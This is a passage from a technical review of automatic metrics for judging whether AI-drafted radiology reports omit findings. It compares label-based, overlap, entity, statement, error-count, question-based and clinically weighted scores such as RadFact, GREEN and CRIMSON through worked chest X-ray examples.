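The "No Finding" label can hide such omissions. Irvin and colleagues' labeler assigns it to any report with no positive or uncertain abnormality from its list, so a report that describes only free air in the abdomen could get the same label as a normal one. Lin and colleagues replaced the label with "Normal" for this reason when they lengthened their list.

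Broad labels hide omissions too. Sharma and colleagues' mapping puts central lines, chest tubes, pacemakers and spinal hardware under Support Devices, so a draft that mentions a patient's pacemaker but omits a misplaced central line gets full credit. Lung Opacity similarly covers anything from a vague infiltrate to pulmonary fibrosis.

The labels also include no details, so a finding reported on the wrong side still counts as covered. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of report metrics, notes that CheXbert F1 ignores severity, so the score stays the same if a draft calls a small effusion large.

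### Silence, denial and uncertainty

The labeler distinguishes four values, but most scores reduce them to two. *STRIVE* (2026), for example, follows earlier work in treating "present" as positive and the other three values as negative. Under that rule, a draft would have a recall of 2/3 whether it omitted the pneumothorax, denied it or called it possible.

This convention also ignores pertinent negatives. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) gives CheXbert's label counts for a public collection of Stanford reports. Pneumothorax was negative 58,631 times and positive 17,879 times, so radiologists ruled it out more than three times as often as they reported it. A score based on positives gives a draft no credit for ruling out pneumothorax, even if the ordering doctor had asked about it.

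Recall also depends on how uncertain labels are treated. In the same counts, pneumonia was positive 4,847 times and uncertain 19,367 times, because an X-ray can seldom settle the diagnosis. If uncertain counts as negative, 80% of the reports that raise pneumonia as a definite or possible diagnosis drop out of the recall calculation. AI drafts could omit "possible pneumonia" from all of those reports without lowering recall.

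The researchers behind the three-label score mentioned earlier handle this better. They group uncertain with positive and count three kinds of error separately:

| Error | Radiologist's report | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Positive or uncertain | Blank |
| Wrong value | Positive or uncertain | Negative |
| Hallucination | Negative | Positive or uncertain |

The example draft would have one omission and no wrong values. If it had stated "no pneumothorax", it would have one wrong value and no omissions.

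However, the definition of hallucination is too narrow. It counts an invented finding only if the radiologist explicitly ruled it out, and radiologists seldom do that for fractures. The Stanford counts include only 3,927 negative labels for fracture among more than 223,000 X-rays. The measure would miss most invented fractures, because they would appear where the radiologist's report doesn't mention fractures.

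### Longer lists

The obvious fix is a longer list. Lin and colleagues' competition expanded the 14 labels to 26 in its first edition and 45 in its second, adding findings such as tuberculosis, rib fracture and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries). They cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, so even 45 is a small sample. The competition tests image classification, but its labels come from reports, and evaluators could use the same list to score draft reports.

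*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the latest edition, has 30 labels for its main task. They include pneumoperitoneum, central venous catheter and hardening of the aorta, but not edema or pneumonia, which are among the original 14. On this list, the example draft would have three of the radiologist's four positive findings (counting the line once), for a recall of 0.75. The same draft scored 0.67 on the 14 labels. Its recall is higher here only because the new list includes aortic calcification, the least important of the findings. Adding labels can therefore make a dangerous omission look less serious unless the evaluator also weights the findings or removes the irrelevant ones.

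In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a longer list specifically for scoring reports. It has 55 labels, which can be combined into 25 broader ones, and each can be present, absent or uncertain. To train their labeler, SRR-BERT, they had three versions of GPT-4 label about 1.5 million statements from reports and kept a label if at least two versions agreed. Five radiologists then reviewed a test set of 1,609 statements.

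The labeler's micro-averaged F1 on the 55 labels was 0.84, but its macro-average was only 0.55. It did well on common findings such as atelectasis (0.94), while its F1 for "suboptimal central line" was 0.19 on 29 examples. The example patient's doctor had asked about line position, and although the longer list includes the relevant label, the software can't assign it reliably. When Delbrouck and colleagues made the labeler predict present, absent and uncertain separately, the macro-average fell to 0.28. Telling whether a report rules out a finding or doesn't mention it is evidently much harder on a long list than recognizing that the finding came up.

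SRR-BERT also did worse on full reports than on single statements. When Delbrouck and colleagues translated the 55 labels back into the original 14, its recall on full reports was 0.48, against 0.59 for CheXbert. It did better than CheXbert when they translated from the 25 broader labels. An evaluator should probably split reports into statements before using SRR-BERT.

Delbrouck and colleagues used the new score on four models that draft reports, all now dated. On the impression section, Microsoft's MAIRA-2 had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.49, while CheXpert-Plus had the same precision but a recall of 0.48. Their F1 scores, 0.50 and 0.46, were much closer than their recall scores.

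In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the 55-label score agreed with radiologists' error counts but CheXbert F1 did not. The counts covered all significant errors, not only omissions.

Much longer lists have existed for years. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and Pertusa, 2019) labeled Spanish chest X-ray reports with 174 findings, 19 diagnoses and 104 locations in the body. *Extracting and Learning Fine-Grained Labels from Chest Radiographs* (2020) used 457 labels, which matched only about 83% of the roughly 102,000 detailed labels extracted from reports. The extracted labels came from unique sentences, so a rare remark counted as much as a stock phrase, and the unmatched 17% probably overstates how much of a typical report the list would miss. Some scores that work from the image use similar lists, such as the 69 findings in *RadRef* (2026).

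Language models make it easier to change the list of findings, because an evaluator can put the new list in the prompt instead of training a new labeler. *MOSAIC* (2025) describes such a labeler and applies it to six chest X-ray datasets. Most labels appear in only one of those datasets, so researchers must translate the labels before comparing coverage scores across datasets, and each translation loses some detail.

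Wang and colleagues used a label-based score when they compared disease categories in Astra's drafts, but CT has no list as standard as the 14 labels. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026) avoids a short fixed list and extracts whatever findings each chest CT report states, with a status for each. A physician on the team checked 500 randomly drawn sentences and found that the extraction had captured 97.9% of the stated findings. This suggests that extracting findings is no longer the main obstacle for chest CT, although the sentences came from radiologists' reports and AI drafts may use different wording. Evaluators would still have to decide which findings to require.

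### CLEAR: 13 conditions and six attributes

Longer lists don't help with details such as size and side. Jiang and colleagues designed CLEAR to score these while keeping the original list, minus "No Finding". A language model fills in a table for each report, with 13 conditions and six attributes:

| Attribute | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|
| Presence | Positive, negative or unclear |
| First occurrence | Whether the condition is new or was there before |
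| Change | Improving, stable, worsening or mixed |
| Severity | Mild, moderate, severe or mixed |
| Descriptive location | Phrases such as "left mid lung atelectasis" |
| Recommendation | Phrases such as "recommend follow-up at 4 weeks" |

CLEAR first compares presence, then compares the other five attributes only for conditions that are positive in both reports. In the example, the draft would lose credit under presence for the pneumothorax, and CLEAR would check whether the draft had described the effusion as moderate and on the left. The presence score therefore measures coverage of the list, while the other scores measure how well the draft describes the findings it covers.

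Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 abnormal reports from MIMIC-CXR. Three radiologists independently labeled each report for the presence of findings and settled disagreements by majority vote and discussion. The figures below are F1 scores for recovering those labels from the text.

| Labeler | Positive, macro | Positive, micro | Negative, macro | Negative, micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
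| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.934 | 0.476 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with five worked examples | 0.794 | 0.924 | 0.744 | 0.958 |
| CheXbert | 0.695 | 0.897 | 0.498 | 0.952 |
| CheXpert rules | 0.674 | 0.888 | 0.522 | 0.948 |

The large language models were clearly better than CheXbert at recognizing positive findings, especially the rarer ones, which a macro-average weights as heavily as common ones. However, GPT-4o was worse than CheXbert at recognizing negatives. The Llama model with examples was nearly as good as GPT-4o on positives and far better on negatives, so it is the better choice for a coverage test that includes pertinent negatives.

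Radiologists also graded the details the models extracted, giving 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for incorrect. GPT-4o averaged 0.78 for first occurrence and for severity, 0.86 for change, 0.87 for location and 0.94 for recommendation. A much smaller Llama model averaged 0.40 for recommendation, partly because it made up phrases.

Jiang and colleagues report that CLEAR's automatic scores correlate with the radiologists' grades at between 0.81 and 0.99. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The highest, 0.994, was calculated from only four pairs of averages, one for each combination of two attributes and two models. It shows that the automatic score ranks a good extractor above a bad one, but not that it agrees with radiologists about individual reports.

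The test also used only radiologists' reports, so it measures how well the software extracts information, not how well CLEAR grades AI drafts. ROUGE-L, one option for comparing locations, scores two phrases by the longest sequence of words they share. "Left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" share two words out of three, so a draft with the wrong side would still score about 0.67. Jiang and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge similarity, which is more sensible when the side matters.

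CLEAR has no separate value for a condition that a report does not mention. The team found the boundary between negative and unmentioned too vague in the labels they started from. For example, "the lungs are clear" denies several conditions without naming them. But without a separate value, CLEAR can't show whether a draft denied a pneumothorax or left it out.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the list of 13 conditions is narrow and that the radiologist's report may be incomplete, as it is in the example.

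## Scoring coverage against a radiologist's report

A reference-based score checks the AI report against the findings in the radiologist's report, so it needs no fixed list. It can therefore detect omissions that the 14 labels cannot, such as free air in the abdomen, but only if the radiologist reported the finding. It would not detect that an AI report had omitted the nodule in the central-line case, because the radiologist missed the nodule too.

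These scores differ mainly in whether they compare words, extracted terms, whole statements, errors or answers to questions. Suppose the radiologist's report in that case reads: "Small right pneumothorax. Moderate left pleural effusion. Well-placed central line. Aortic calcification. Normal heart. No consolidation." The AI draft is identical except that it omits the first sentence.

### Word overlap

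BLEU and ROUGE come from research on translation and summarization. BLEU measures how many of the draft's words and short word sequences also appear in the radiologist's report, and penalizes drafts shorter than that report. It is a precision score, so an omission lowers it only through the length penalty. ROUGE-L combines precision and recall over the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both reports.

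All 13 words of the example draft appear in order in the radiologist's 16-word report. BLEU therefore equals its brevity penalty, exp(1 − 16/13) ≈ 0.79, and ROUGE-L, with precision and recall weighted equally, is 26/29 ≈ 0.90.

Suppose the draft opened with "No pneumothorax." It would contradict the radiologist on the question the doctor asked. But the extra length and the shared word "pneumothorax" would raise BLEU to 0.87, and ROUGE-L would stay at 0.90.

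Word overlap can also be low when two reports agree, since "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" mean the same thing but share no words. Overlap scores remain popular. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) counted 90 works that used BLEU and 81 that used ROUGE-L, against five that used the entity-based scores described next. Overlap scores are useful for comparison with older papers, but an evaluator measuring coverage can ignore them.

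### Entities and relations

For *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had radiologists mark up 500 chest X-ray reports and trained a model to do the same. The model picks out entities, words or short phrases that name a body part or an observation, and labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It then links entities with three kinds of relation: one entity modifies another, an observation is located at a body part, or one observation suggests another.

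"Small right pneumothorax" yields three entities and two relations, because "small" modifies "pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" is located at "right". "No consolidation" yields one entity, "consolidation", labeled definitely absent. Because the label is part of the entity, a draft that reports no pneumothorax does not match a report that describes one.

The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* sets out how to calculate RadGraph-F1:

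1. The model turns both reports into graphs, with entities as points and relations as arrows between them.
2. The software counts the entities that match in both wording and label.
3. It counts the relations that match in type and at both ends.
4. It calculates one F1 for entities and another for relations, and averages the two.

Here is the calculation for the example, with the entities marked up by hand. Another annotator might split a phrase differently.

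| | Radiologist's report | AI draft | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Relations | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

RadGraph-F1 is 0.87. The recall column is the part that measures coverage, although papers usually publish only the F1.

Even entity recall does not measure the share of findings covered, because it gives more weight to findings the radiologist described in more words. The effusion contributes four entities and the absent consolidation only one. Many entities are also not findings. Of the roughly 6.2 million that Jain and colleagues' model extracted from MIMIC-CXR, 44% were body parts.

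*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) proposed three versions of the RadGraph score. The loosest compares entities and their labels. A stricter one also checks whether each entity has a relation, and the strictest also checks the relation's type and target. All three come to about 0.88 in the example, but the choice of version can change the score on real drafts. When Microsoft's researchers scored the same MAIRA-2 drafts on MIMIC-CXR, the averaged version gave 34.6 (out of 100) and the middle version from 2022 gave 39.6. RadGraph scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same implementation.

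The 2022 paper mainly aimed to train models to raise these scores. Training on the middle version raised that score from 20.2 to 34.7 on MIMIC-CXR. F1 on the five CheXbert labels also rose, from 44.8 to 62.2, so the model had not merely learned to exploit the score. Still, a score is weaker evidence when developers have trained the model to raise it. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* continues the practice, using the average of the three versions as a training reward.

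Extraction errors add some noise. Jain and colleagues' model had an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on reports from the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, and 0.91 and 0.73 on Stanford reports. If the model fails to extract a finding from the draft, the score wrongly counts that finding as an omission.

RadGraph-F1 also requires matching words. A draft that says "enlarged heart" where the radiologist wrote "cardiomegaly" is scored as having one omission and one false finding. RaTEScore avoids this by representing each entity as a list of numbers and comparing entities by cosine similarity, so synonyms match. *RadAgents* (2025) describes RaTEScore as an F1-like calculation. According to Xu and colleagues, it also weights entities by their importance for diagnosis, which should make a missed pneumothorax lower the score more than a missed adjective.

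Matching by similarity can give a draft some credit for a finding it omits, based on the closest entity it does include. Pneumothorax and pleural effusion both involve the space around the lung, so the effusion in the example might earn some credit for the missing pneumothorax. The final score doesn't show whether this has happened.

### Statements

RadFact compares whole statements, which are closer to what a radiologist would call a finding. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *MAIRA-2*, the paper on Microsoft's drafting model. It works in three steps:

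1. A language model splits each report into statements that contain at most one finding. A sentence ruling out consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax becomes three statements.
2. For each statement in the radiologist's report, a language model decides whether the draft entails it, meaning that the statement must be true if the draft is. The model has to cite the sentences it relied on.
3. The model repeats this in the other direction, checking each statement in the draft against the radiologist's report.

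The results are two fractions:

logical recall = radiologist's statements that the draft entails / all of the radiologist's statements

logical precision = draft's statements that the radiologist's report entails / all of the draft's statements

Logical recall comes closest to scoring coverage directly. It is the coverage formula with the radiologist's statements as the required findings and every weight set to 1. In the example, the draft entails five of the six statements, so recall is 5/6 ≈ 0.83, and precision is 5/5 = 1.

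RadFact counts a statement as not entailed whether the draft contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so recall is the same in both cases. Only precision changes, falling to 5/6 if the draft states "no pneumothorax".

Entailment is a strict test, so recall can be low even when the draft names every abnormality. If the radiologist wrote that a pneumothorax had improved and the draft reports a pneumothorax without mentioning the change, the whole statement counts as missing. A draft that mentions only a left effusion does not cover "bilateral effusions", although a draft that mentions bilateral effusions does cover "left effusion".

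The splitting step also removes some content before scoring begins. Bannur and colleagues told the language model to drop clinical interpretation, recommendations and remarks on image quality. Only 3.4% of the pneumonia mentions that an automatic labeler found in the original reports remained after splitting, because radiologists usually present pneumonia as an interpretation of an opacity. A draft could therefore leave out nearly every "suggests pneumonia", or "recommend CT" after describing a nodule, without losing recall.

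Bannur and colleagues scored drafts by MAIRA-2 and its predecessor on the MIMIC-CXR test set, and the results are a good argument for reporting recall separately:

| Score (out of 100) | MAIRA-1 | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words) | 14.2 | 23.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 28.9 | 38.4 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 24.3 | 34.6 |
| RadFact logical precision | 48.3 | 52.9 |
| RadFact logical recall | 47.2 | 48.2 |

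RadGraph-F1 rose by more than 40% in relative terms, while recall rose by one point, with overlapping confidence intervals. The new model covered almost exactly as much of what radiologists had written as the earlier one did, although the first three rows alone would suggest it was far better. One likely explanation is that MAIRA-2 also received the earlier report and the sections on technique and comparison, which would help it reproduce the radiologists' phrasing. When the researchers trained a version without the side-view image and the technique section, the word-overlap scores fell significantly, but the RadFact scores barely changed.

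RadFact gives every omission the same weight, whether or not it is clinically significant, so a recall of 48% does not mean that half of the important findings were missing. On a different set of images, from a mix of US hospitals, MAIRA-2's logical recall was above 70%. When a thoracic radiologist corrected 20 of MAIRA-2's drafts for those images, 15 of the 25 corrections were for omissions, and only two of those omissions were clinically significant.

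The language model that judges entailment, Llama 3 70B, was right in 92% of its decisions in Bannur and colleagues' test. If its errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.92 to the sixth power) of judging all six statements in the example correctly. This makes it accurate enough for averaging scores over thousands of reports, but not for deciding whether one draft is complete.

*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer score of this type. It also uses a language model to split the reports into single findings and match them, but fixed code calculates the score. A rule forbids matching two statements that cannot both be true, so "no effusion" never gets credit against "effusion". For a less specific match, such as "lung nodule" for "left upper lobe nodule", the credit is cut to a third for each respect in which one statement is broader than the other. Missing details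 such as size or severity reduce the credit by a quarter or a half.

RadSEM's main contribution on missed findings is to score abnormal and normal statements separately. For each class,

F1 = 2M / (2M + omitted + unsupported)

where M is the matched credit, "omitted" counts the radiologist's statements with no match in the draft, and "unsupported" counts the draft's statements with no match in the radiologist's report. Then

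RadSEM = 0.9 × F1 (abnormal) + 0.1 × F1 (normal)

A draft therefore can't make up for missed abnormalities with a long list of normal structures. RadSEM treats all devices as abnormal, including the central line in the example. The draft has three of the four abnormal statements, for an F1 of 6/7, and it has all of the normal ones. The total is 0.9 × 0.857 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.87. This is higher than RadFact's recall, partly because F1 also counts precision.

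Yang and colleagues give an example in which the radiologist reported six abnormalities and the altered report denied two of them, mild scoliosis and a prominent aortic knob (the upper curve of the aorta). Recall for abnormalities was 4/6 ≈ 0.67, but F1 for abnormalities was 0.80 and the final score was 0.814. If the altered report had left out the two findings instead of denying them, the score would have been 0.82, so the score barely distinguishes denial from omission. The score would also have been the same if the two findings had been pneumothoraces, because every abnormality carries equal weight.

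### Errors

In *GREEN* (2024), Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to list the errors in a draft report. They prompted GPT-4 to compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then used its answers to train the model, which is small enough for hospitals to run themselves. They made 20,000 of the pairs by deleting and shuffling sentences in real reports, which gave the model many examples of omissions.

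The model sorts errors into six categories taken from an earlier study in which six radiologists counted errors in drafts. The examples here are variations on the central-line case.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) False finding | The draft adds a rib fracture |
| (b) Missing finding | The draft leaves out the pneumothorax |
| (c) Wrong location | The draft puts the effusion on the right |
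| (d) Wrong severity | The draft calls the moderate effusion large |
| (e) Comparison that the radiologist did not make | The draft calls the effusion unchanged, with no earlier image mentioned |
| (f) Missing comparison | The radiologist wrote that the effusion had grown, and the draft says only that there is one |

Categories (b), a missed finding, and (f), a missed change from a prior study, are both omissions, so an evaluator who counts only (b) will undercount omissions. Missed changes can affect care, since a growing effusion may need treatment that a stable one does not.

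Within each category, the model separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. It also counts the findings on which the two reports agree. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

or 0 if no findings match. In the example there are five matched findings and one significant error, so GREEN is 5/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.83.

When omissions are the only errors, GREEN is recall with insignificant omissions left out. When there are other errors, the score combines them with the omissions, so a draft with five matched findings and one effusion of the wrong size also scores 0.83. The model's full output includes a count for each category, so an evaluator can calculate recall from the matched and missing findings, which is more useful for a coverage test than the GREEN score.

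GREEN depends heavily on the model's judgment of significance. If the model classified a small pneumothorax as insignificant, the example draft would score a perfect 1.0. That classification would probably be wrong for a patient who has just had a central line inserted, but the prompt that Ostmeier and colleagues published contains only the two reports, not the indication. Unless one of the reports mentions the procedure, nothing in the model's input shows that the ordering doctor asked about pneumothorax.

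The prompt also lists missing findings as an error category but, oddly, tells the model to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. A model that followed this literally would never count an omission. In practice the model does count omissions, but perhaps not all of them. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that every language-model judge it tested undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. If GREEN does too, it will score the least complete drafts too highly.

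RadCliQ is a composite score that is also meant to reflect errors but does not list them. It comes from a 2023 study in which researchers compared automatic scores with the judgments of six radiologists. According to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, the existing scores misinterpreted some clinical errors and missed others. The researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the radiologists' error counts from four other scores: BLEU, RadGraph-F1, the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert representations, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling.

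A lower RadCliQ is better because the score predicts errors. But RadCliQ doesn't show how many of those errors are omissions, and the metrics it combines have the weaknesses already described. In the MAIRA comparison, RadCliQ improved from 3.10 to 2.64 while RadFact's recall barely changed.

### Questions

Another way to score a draft is to check whether it answers the same questions as the radiologist's report. ICARE (2025) has a language model write multiple-choice questions from each report. *Cerebra* (2026), a paper on an AI system for assessing dementia, uses this method with ten questions from each report. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option for insufficient evidence. The score is how often the answers from the two reports agree, given both as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

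The questions written from the radiologist's report are the ones that test coverage. For example, one question might be which side the pneumothorax is on. The example draft doesn't mention a pneumothorax, so a careful model would choose "insufficient evidence", which would disagree with the answer based on the radiologist's report. If the draft denied the pneumothorax, the model would probably choose a different wrong answer. ICARE can therefore distinguish an omitted finding from a denied one if the evaluator looks at the individual answers and not just the overall agreement.

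The choice of questions also implicitly weights the findings. If three of the ten questions concern the pneumothorax, missing it lowers agreement by 30 points, and if none do, missing it doesn't affect the score. A language model asked for clinically meaningful questions may well focus on the urgent findings, but the evaluator should check that it has.

*ReportQA* (2026) uses questions built from fixed templates instead. A language model answers them using only the draft, and the QAScore is the share it gets right. Templates make the questions more consistent between patients and can cover details beyond whether a finding is present. But like a fixed list, the questions leave out any finding that has no template.

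When the researchers tested several vision-language models this way, the models' reports showed a strong bias toward negative answers. Asking a model questions about the image worked better than having it write a report and then extracting answers from the text. This suggests that a model can leave a finding out of its report even though it would have identified the finding if asked. A coverage test should therefore score the draft that the radiologist will see, not the model's answers to questions.

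The same bias can make overall accuracy misleading. If 80% of the questions have a negative answer, a draft that lists every finding as absent would score 0.80. Accuracy on the questions with a positive answer is the better measure of missed findings.

### CT and other imaging

Most of these methods assume a chest X-ray. Jain and colleagues annotated only chest X-ray reports, and RadFact's published prompts refer to chest X-rays throughout. An evaluator could rewrite the prompts for CT fairly easily, but would then need to check the results again.

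Ostmeier and colleagues tried GREEN on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports. The reports had about nine significant errors each, and the count from GREEN's chest X-ray version differed from the reference count by more than five on average. Further training on CT, MRI and ultrasound reports reduced the gap to about three, which is still large for a test of completeness. Yang and colleagues tested RadSEM on 2,448 reports from one hospital, including CT and MRI. These were real reports with errors added on purpose, so the results don't show how the score handles AI drafts.

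CT reports also tend to be longer, so a single omission lowers the score less. If a draft matched 30 findings in an abdominal report and missed one significant finding, its GREEN score would be 30/31 ≈ 0.97, even if the missed finding were a ruptured bowel.

### Equal credit for unequal findings

Here are the scores for the example draft and two variants. One variant denies the pneumothorax, and the other reports it correctly but leaves out the aortic calcification, the least important finding in the report.

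| Score | Silent on pneumothorax | Denies pneumothorax | Silent on aortic calcification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| RadFact logical recall | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RadSEM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GREEN | 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.83 | 1.00 |

The GREEN score is given as a range because the model may count the denial as one error or two. The score of 1.00 is what GREEN gives if the model treats the missing calcification as insignificant, as it should.

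RadFact and RadSEM give the same score to a draft that misses a pneumothorax and one that misses an age-related calcification. BLEU gives a higher score to the draft that misses the pneumothorax. RadGraph-F1 ranks the two drafts correctly, but only because the radiologist used three words for the pneumothorax and two for the calcification. Only GREEN scores them differently for a clinical reason.

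But GREEN's 0.83 is a high score for a draft that doesn't answer the doctor's main question. GREEN judges significance only for errors, so matching the normal heart or the aortic calcification earns as much credit as matching the effusion. RadFact weights every finding equally, including those the draft gets wrong or omits. If the radiologist had listed four more normal structures and the draft had repeated them, both scores would rise to 9/10 without the draft becoming any safer.

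Like CRIMSON, these scores would penalize the example draft for mentioning the nodule that the radiologist missed. GREEN would probably count the nodule as a significant false finding and fall to 5/7 ≈ 0.71. RadFact's recall would stay the same, but its precision would drop to 5/6.

CRIMSON accounts for the unequal importance of findings by weighting each one. A simpler approach is to keep RadFact's method and calculate recall on smaller sets of statements. For the example draft, recall is 5/6 on all statements, 3/4 on the abnormal ones and 1/2 on the two that answer the doctor's question about the line and the pneumothorax. The last figure should worry an evaluator most. RadFact, RadSEM and GREEN also record which of the radiologist's findings had no match, so a radiologist can read that list to see what the drafts leave out.

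## Weighting missed findings by clinical consequence

CRIMSON, which Baharoon and colleagues published in March 2026, has the most developed scheme for weighting findings by clinical consequence. It penalizes a draft four times as heavily for missing an urgent finding as for failing to mention a well-placed central line.

### Tiers and weights

A language model (GPT-5.2 in the published tests) extracts only the abnormal findings from the radiologist's report and from the draft, then assigns each to one of four tiers.

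| Tier | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs) |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate pleural effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck), well-placed device |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Degenerative spine changes, winding aorta |

The team wrote the rubric with cardiothoracic radiologists, who specialize in chest imaging. The rubric separates the two lowest tiers because radiologists vary widely in how often they mention expected findings, so penalizing a draft for omitting those findings would add noise to the score.

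A finding's tier can depend on the patient's age and the indication. For example, aortic calcification can belong in a different tier at age 75 than at 25. Baharoon and colleagues released software in which age and indication are optional inputs, so an evaluator who leaves them out gets tiers that don't account for them.

### The formula

When a finding appears in both reports, the model checks eight details: location or side, severity, appearance, measurements, certainty, underinterpretation, overinterpretation and change over time. A finding with weight w and n errors serious enough to alter treatment earns

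credit = w × w / (w + 0.5n)

This is why one serious error leaves an urgent finding with two-thirds of its credit and an actionable one with half. The score for the whole draft is

CRIMSON = (C − F) / W

where C is the total credit for findings in both reports, F is the total weight of the draft's false findings, and W is the total weight of the abnormal findings in the radiologist's report.

In the central-line case, the radiologist reported a pneumothorax (1.0), a moderate effusion (0.5), a well-placed line (0.25) and an aortic calcification typical for the patient's age (0), so W is 1.75. The draft omitted only the pneumothorax, so C is 0.75, F is 0, and the score is 0.75/1.75 ≈ 0.43. Without weights, the draft covered five of the radiologist's six statements, or 0.83. Dropping the two normal statements lowers that to 0.75, and applying the weights lowers it to 0.43.

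If F is larger than C, the score is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C. This keeps the score above −1 however many invented findings the draft contains. A draft that omits every real finding and includes one invented urgent finding would score −0.5.

A normal template scores 0 because C and F are both 0. Baharoon and colleagues chose this zero point because they assume a radiologist starts from such a template and adds the abnormalities.

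*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses its own score to compare 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models with a template that reports every scan as normal. Several chest X-ray models beat the template, but most of the CT models made more clinically significant errors than it did, because they added more unsupported findings than they reported correct ones. The template misses every abnormality, so beating it is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

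### Where the weighted score falls short

Here is how CRIMSON would score other versions of the draft, assuming the model assigns the tiers above.

| Draft | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on the pneumothorax | 0.75/1.75 | 0.43 |
| Denies the pneumothorax | 0.75/1.75 | 0.43 |
| Reports the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 1.42/1.75 | 0.81 |
| Complete except for the effusion | 1.25/1.75 | 0.71 |
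| Complete except for the calcification | 1.75/1.75 | 1.00 |
| Silent on the pneumothorax, but reports the nodule | (0.75 − 0.5)/1.75 | 0.14 |

The weights achieve their main purpose, since a draft now loses far more points for missing the pneumothorax than for missing the effusion, and none for missing the calcification. But a draft that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side scores higher than one that omits the effusion, which is hard to defend if a doctor might act on the report. A draft that denies the pneumothorax also gets the same score as one that doesn't mention it, because the model does not score normal statements such as "no pneumothorax".

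The 8 mm nodule that the radiologist missed is a bigger problem because W does not include it, so the draft loses nothing by omitting it. If the radiologist had reported the nodule, the same draft would have scored 0.75/2.25 ≈ 0.33. Against the actual report, mentioning the nodule lowers the draft's score from 0.43 to 0.14, although it makes the draft safer. Weighting can't correct errors in the reference report.

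The result also depends on the tier the language model assigns. The pneumothorax in the example is small, while the rubric's example of an urgent finding is a tension pneumothorax. If the model put the small one in the second tier, the draft would score 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. Baharoon and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's tiers with those of three radiologists, for errors that both the model and the radiologist had identified. The tiers matched for 75% to 82% of these errors, depending on the radiologist, and most mismatches were between neighboring tiers. This is reasonable agreement for this kind of judgment, but moving a finding one tier down from urgent halves its weight.

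Published scores may also come from different models. The team trained a version of MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, to imitate GPT-5's output so that hospitals could run CRIMSON without sending reports elsewhere. The software uses this version by default. This version's agreement with the radiologists was slightly lower, at 74% to 80%.

A report that misses an emergency can still score well if it covers many other findings. Suppose a patient in intensive care has a pneumothorax and six actionable findings. A draft that omits only the pneumothorax would score 3/4 = 0.75. Baharoon and colleagues want the omission of a life-threatening abnormality to dominate the evaluation, but their formula does not guarantee this when a patient has many abnormalities.

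The evaluator can avoid this by adding up the error weights without dividing by W, which gives 1.0 in both cases. On 50 cases in which six radiologists had counted significant errors, this total agreed better with their counts than the CRIMSON score did (tau of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 to 0.71). For a safety test, reporting recall for each tier is better still. The example draft includes 0 of 1 urgent findings and 1 of 1 actionable findings, and these figures do not depend on the weights assigned to the tiers.

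### RadJudge and RadPref

Baharoon and colleagues built two tests of whether scores agree with radiologists' judgment. One of them, RadJudge, has 30 cases, three in each of 10 categories. Each case has two or more drafts and a ranking that three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on. A score passes if it ranks the drafts in the same order or, when the radiologists consider drafts equivalent, if it scores them within 0.01 of each other.

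| Score | Cases passed (of 30) | Patient context (of 3) | Normal findings (of 3) | Clinical significance (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GREEN | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CheXbert | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| RaTEScore | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| RadCliQ | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BERTScore | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RadGraph | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

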